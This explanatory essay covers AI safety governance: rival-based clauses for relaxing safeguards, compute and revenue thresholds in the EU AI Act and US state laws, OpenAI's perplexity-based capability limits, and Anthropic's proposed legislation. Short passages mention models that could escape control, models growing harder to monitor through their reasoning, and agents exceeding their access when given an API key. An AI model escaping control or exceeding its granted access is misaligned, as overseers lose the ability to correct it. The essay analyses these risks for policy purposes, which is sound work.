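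Companies have difficulty determining whether a rival's model has passed a safety threshold. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it hadn't established whether its own model had passed the relevant threshold, and it knows much less about other companies' models. A rival's published scores may come from different tests or exaggerate what the model can do.

Safeguards are even harder to assess from outside, because companies keep some of them confidential and a model's answers don't reveal them all. For example, an outsider might miss a system that monitors accounts for suspicious patterns and conclude that the company has no protection. Companies also lack rigorous ways to measure how well their own safeguards work. They sometimes test each other's models, which could help.

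Errors compound across the three steps. If a company had an 80 per cent chance of being right at each step, and the errors were independent, it would be right at all three only 51 per cent of the time. The errors are also probably biased, because a company under commercial pressure has a financial incentive to believe that its rival is careless.

OpenAI's experience supports this criticism. In a post on 30 November 2026, it wrote that it increasingly makes important safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". Its clause requires it to confirm rigorously that a rival's safeguards are not comparable. If OpenAI doesn't know what standards its rivals follow, it will rarely be able to meet that condition, which may be why it hasn't used the clause.

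### When total risk stays the same

The third step depends on the type of harm. For deliberate misuse, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues argue that lowering safeguards would leave the risk unchanged only if several conditions all held. Attackers would have to know about the rival's unsafe model and be able to switch to it easily, and using two unsafe models together would have to give them no advantage over using one.

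Suppose 1,000 people want help with an attack, and the rival's model helps anyone who asks. 700 of them know about that model and can use it. The other 300 use only the careful company's model, which helps 1 per cent of them, so 703 people get help. If the careful company relaxes its safeguards and its model helps 20 per cent, the total rises to 760, or about 8 per cent more. The company is still far more protective than its rival, as OpenAI's clause requires. The clause gives no figure for a "meaningful" increase, so OpenAI decides whether 8 per cent is one.

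The condition about combining models is the least likely to hold. An attacker could give the innocent-looking parts of a task to a very capable model and the rest to a weaker one that never refuses. The attacker may therefore do more damage with two models that have different strengths than with either alone.

The argument doesn't apply to accidents. If a model sometimes gives dangerous medical advice, the number of people harmed grows with the number who use it, whatever other companies' models do. A model that could escape control also adds risk regardless of what other models do. If one carelessly built model has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster, a second with the same independent chance raises the total to almost 2 per cent.

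The reasoning seems strongest for protecting a model's weights. If anyone can download an equally capable model, a thief gains little by stealing the weights. Google DeepMind's clause covers roughly this case, and the EU's Code of Practice appears to let companies compare their models with open ones when making decisions about security. It is less clear whether the Code allows this comparison for other safeguards.

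### How standards slip

Even if companies made every comparison correctly, their standards could fall. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues describe a sudden version and a gradual one. In the sudden version, a "race to the bottom", one company abandons its safeguards and the others lower theirs to avoid a competitive disadvantage. Suppose five companies keep their violation rates below 1 per cent, and a sixth releases an equally capable model with a rate of 40 per cent. A rule that required the five only to stay more protective than the sixth would let all their rates rise to 39 per cent. OpenAI's clause also requires that total risk not rise meaningfully, so preventing such a decline would depend mostly on how total risk is judged.

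The gradual version, the "boiling frog", is the "risk creep" described earlier, spread over several companies. If ten companies in turn each raise total risk by 2 per cent, the total rises by 22 per cent, even though no single decision looked serious. A regulator that monitored the total could notice this, but a company that looks only at its own contribution might not.

In other industries, a competitor's failures seldom lower the standard. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues remark that an airline would struggle to persuade a regulator that it needs fewer precautions because another airline has killed more passengers. A principle in European transport regulation also sets a relative standard, but it uses good practice as the baseline, requiring a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art.

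A company that used such a clause might also have trouble in court. Adopting a safeguard shows that it recognised the risk, so it can't easily claim later that the harm was unforeseeable. It also might not escape liability by arguing that the harm would have happened anyway. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues compare this to a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two would have caused the disease. Each mine could argue that its own precautions would have made no difference, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold all five liable.

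### Laws that apply above a certain size

The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. Its developer must assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can apply the same rules to a model below that threshold.

California's SB 53 starts at 10²⁶ operations, ten times higher, and adds a revenue test. Any developer above the computing threshold must publish basic information about a new model and report critical incidents. Developers whose revenue, including that of affiliated companies, exceeded $500 million in the previous year must also publish and follow a safety framework. New York's final RAISE Act uses the same two figures. Illinois has passed a similar law that includes the annual audit described earlier.

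Four invented companies show how the rules differ:

| Training operations | Annual revenue | EU presumption of systemic risk | Must publish a framework in California |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10²⁶ | $20 billion | Yes | Yes |
| 3 × 10²⁶ | $100 million | Yes | No, lighter duties only |
| 3 × 10²⁵ | $20 billion | Yes | No |
| 5 × 10²⁴ | $20 billion | No | No |

The second company may have raised billions from investors and trained a model as capable as the first company's. These laws also don't set a maximum violation rate for any company. Two companies above every size limit can still have very different safety thresholds, because each writes its own framework.

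One argument for lighter duties on small companies is that the fixed costs of compliance weigh more heavily on them. Another is that a chatbot with few users causes fewer accidents than an equally unreliable one with many. A new danger is also most likely to appear first in the largest training runs, so a regulator with few staff has good reason to start with those runs.

The main problem with exempting small companies from safety thresholds is misuse, since an attacker can choose the least safe model regardless of the size of the company that made it. Exemptions based on revenue are especially hard to defend, because a company can give away a dangerous model and earn nothing from it.

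Computing limits also become outdated as developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, believes such gains are a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. If the computing needed for a given ability halved every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 1.25 × 10²⁵ in three years. That would be far below California's limit and only slightly above the EU's.

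A law could reduce paperwork for small companies without relaxing their safety limits. They might file shorter reports and have simpler audits but still have to meet the same maximum violation rate as large companies on questions about biological weapons. This would answer most of the complaint about cost without giving attackers an easier target. It wouldn't help a small company that can't afford to make a safe model, but the limit should stop such a company.

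### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

In a post of 30 November, OpenAI proposes limits, which can change over time, on how far AI exceeds human intelligence. It also proposes that developers be required to show that their safeguards are sufficient before they go beyond each of a series of capability thresholds. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) attributes the post to Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman.

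The post presents shared standards as a way to remove the penalty for caution. OpenAI cites its decision to pause training and testing of its most capable models in September, which it says came at "a real competitive cost". Under a shared standard, rivals facing the same problem would have had to stop too. OpenAI has a commercial interest in that outcome, but the public could also benefit from it.

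The limits would rely largely on perplexity, as Pachocki had proposed on 22 November. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it gave probability p to the token that actually came next, its loss on that token is −ln p. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss:

perplexity = e^(average of −ln p).

Suppose a model gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8 to the three tokens that come next. Its losses are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, which average 0.77, so its perplexity is about 2.2. On average, it is as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.2 equally likely tokens. The average loss is the log-perplexity, which OpenAI publishes.

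In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki gives several reasons for using this number. Most benchmarks written for GPT-3 were too easy by the time of GPT-4, while perplexity has remained informative from GPT-2 onwards. Benchmarks also measure only the abilities their designers thought to test. When OpenAI moved to a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76, the model began to solve open mathematics problems that some of his colleagues had worked on for years, and nobody had known beforehand that this would happen at that score. He expects further surprises and concedes that OpenAI may not be testing for them.

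He also expects AI systems to contribute to research on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. He thinks this could produce a rush of discoveries like the one in mathematics as early as 2027, and that safety work could not keep up. A limit on perplexity would apply whether people or AI systems made the discoveries. It would also give developers some warning, because perplexity falls gradually during pretraining and they can watch it approach the limit.

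Pachocki gave one example of progress that would lift the first limit: a successor to the current method of reading a model's step-by-step reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI chose monitoring as the first condition because more capable models have become harder to monitor. The idea resembles the paired conditions on ability and safeguards that Stelling and colleagues recommend, but OpenAI has specified neither condition. Pachocki set no first limit or date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), citing Reuters, adds that he didn't specify how to measure the progress needed to lift the limit or who would verify it.

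### Why the scores are hard to compare

Companies divide text into tokens differently, and this changes the score even when their models predict equally well. Suppose two models read the same 1,000-byte text and have the same total loss:

| | First company | Second company |
|---|---|---|
| Total loss on the text | 200 | 200 |
| Number of tokens | 250 | 200 |
| Log-perplexity (loss per token) | 0.80 | 1.00 |
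| Loss in bits per byte | 0.29 | 0.29 |

If the shared limit were a log-perplexity of 0.90, the first company would have to stop and the second could continue. O’Shei (2026) raises this objection in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*. The objection is correct, but developers could address it fairly simply by reporting loss per byte, as in the last row, which doesn't depend on how they divide the text. Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, has suggested this, and Taylor and McCoy propose another adjustment in *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*.

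The choice of test text is a bigger problem. OpenAI measures perplexity on its own code, so a model trained on less code would score worse and seem less capable than it is. A developer could stay within the limit with a model that was weak at programming but dangerously good at biology. Pachocki notes that code is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3 for much the same reason. Measuring perplexity on several kinds of text would reduce the problem.

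Outsiders would also need access to the model as it was at the end of pretraining, which customers normally don't get. In the only direct comparison so far, Microsoft tested its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's text, with OpenAI's permission, and reported a log-perplexity of 0.819, which it said was close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. The figures are comparable because both companies divide text in the same way. Suleyman called the access to OpenAI's test data a special case. An independent body could make such comparisons routine if it kept a secret collection of texts and companies let it test their base models on them.

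A more serious weakness, which Pachocki concedes, is that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same score on OpenAI's graph, although GPT-5.2 came almost three years later and is much more capable. Nearly all of the progress in between came from reasoning and other training after pretraining, so a perplexity limit set just beyond GPT-4 would have allowed almost all of it. The philosopher Toby Ord also suspects that the graph's shape may be partly an artefact of how OpenAI measured it, though thezvi doubts this.

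Equal steps in the score may also not represent equal steps in ability. No model can predict text perfectly, so log-perplexity has a floor above zero, and nobody knows where it is. An improvement from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove 17 per cent of the avoidable loss if the floor were 0.40, but 38 per cent if it were 0.60. Pachocki acknowledges this, and expects small gains near the floor to correspond to larger jumps in intelligence.

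O'Shei would rather test what models do in isolated environments, including whether they respect the limits on their access. He writes that perplexity can't show what an agent will do "when handed an API key", meaning access to other software. That would be a strong objection to using perplexity alone, but OpenAI proposes to combine it with other evaluations. Ajeya Cotra of METR calls perplexity a natural measure to build limits around. It seems best suited to signaling that a model needs a closer look, as computing limits do now, and unlike them it accounts for more efficient pretraining.

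### Anthropic's proposals for legislation

Amodei published his proposals on the same day as OpenAI's post. He wants Congress to bind every company that develops AI at or near the frontier. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) summarises his five principles:

1. Companies would assess the risks before they start to train a new frontier model or use it internally, as well as before release, and would disclose serious incidents.
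2. Government bodies or licensed third parties would test and audit models, and the authorities could block those that posed an unacceptable risk.
3. Independent evaluators would have access close to that of employees.
4. Companies would wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors, and the authorities could extend the wait.
5. The authorities could block the training or use of a model that lacked the safety and security required for its level of capability.

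The fifth principle would create a common minimum standard like the one Anterola and colleagues propose, which a government would enforce. OpenAI's post doesn't mention enforcement. Neither company has said at what levels its rules would apply. thezvi, who wants Anthropic to publish its own perplexity scores, complains that Anthropic prefers capability tests but hasn't named a concrete alternative measure.

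Anthropic has begun to follow some of these principles voluntarily, and the fourth shows how much competition may hold a company back. Anthropic is testing a wait of 14 days, which is between a sixth and a quarter of what Amodei wants the law to require. There may be practical reasons to start small, but a company that waited 90 days alone would give its rivals a considerable advantage. For comparison, 134 days separated the two Anthropic releases in the earlier calculation of the rate of progress. (During the wait, Anthropic can still use the new model for safety and security research if it has judged the model safe to use internally.)

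Anthropic has also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. This delay doesn't commit the company to future ones. According to thezvi, Anthropic stated in its stock market listing documents that its call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

Amodei doesn't think voluntary promises are enough. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports his view that a single company could put the public at risk by retreating from its commitments. Anthropic changed its own policy in February, which shows how easily a company can revise such a commitment.

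### A floor or a ceiling

A federal law could raise standards in states that have none, but it could also stop states from requiring more. Amodei wants it to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. He also insists, in passages thezvi quotes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that companies should remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with the law.

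Earlier in the autumn, Anthropic had shown congressional offices a weaker draft bill. It would have replaced some state rules, but Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, later said the company would revise that part. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (thezvi) includes his reply. Cimino defended common federal standards on matters such as disclosing tests, and said some of Amodei's ideas were too new to put into legal language.

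The draft also set strict conditions for suspending a model. According to *Anthropic đề xuất cơ chế đình chỉ các mô hình AI*, a report in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Gia Lai, the danger had to be foreseeable and imminent, and the possible harm had to exceed the same levels as in the state laws. An evaluator that found such a danger would have 72 hours to inform the Commerce Department, which could then ask a federal court in Washington to suspend the model. A model that could help someone build a weapon might not count as an imminent danger until somebody had started to build one. Under the principles of 30 November, by contrast, the authorities could act as soon as a model fell short of the required standard.

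### The critics

Some critics think the proposals would do far too little. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control," according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). A ban would also hold all competitors to the same limit, the strictest one. Amodei rejects a pause because he expects authoritarian states to keep developing AI anyway, and because he believes that companies can build AI safely and that its benefits are great.

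Other critics distrust the companies proposing the rules. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to Amodei's first essay in September, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial competition can lead to a race to the bottom. But he objected to letting the industry regulate itself, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* mentions a related worry, that tighter rules could restrict competition and give established companies more influence over standards. The November proposals partly address Karpf's objection, since they would give public authorities the power to block a model. The other worry remains, because the first companies to propose a measure or a threshold may well shape the final version.

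thezvi supports most of the principles but doubts that they would have much effect on a company that wanted to evade them. He thinks xAI or Meta could easily produce a risk report that satisfied the law and revealed little, and that Anthropic, OpenAI or Google could do the same. His example is Anthropic, which wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 while keeping its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate document. A common floor would need measurable conditions to prevent this, and the companies have yet to propose them.

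An American law also wouldn't bind developers in China. InfoCom reports that President Trump has argued for lighter rules because China might catch up, which applies the reasoning of the marginal-risk clauses to countries. Amodei wants to protect the American lead so that American companies have time to be careful. He would block shipments of chips and chip-making equipment to China and cut off remote access from China to data centres. These measures might slow the training of the next Chinese model, but a model whose weights are already public can't be withdrawn. If such a model were as capable as the leading American ones and had weaker safeguards, OpenAI could cite it as a reason to lower its own safeguards.
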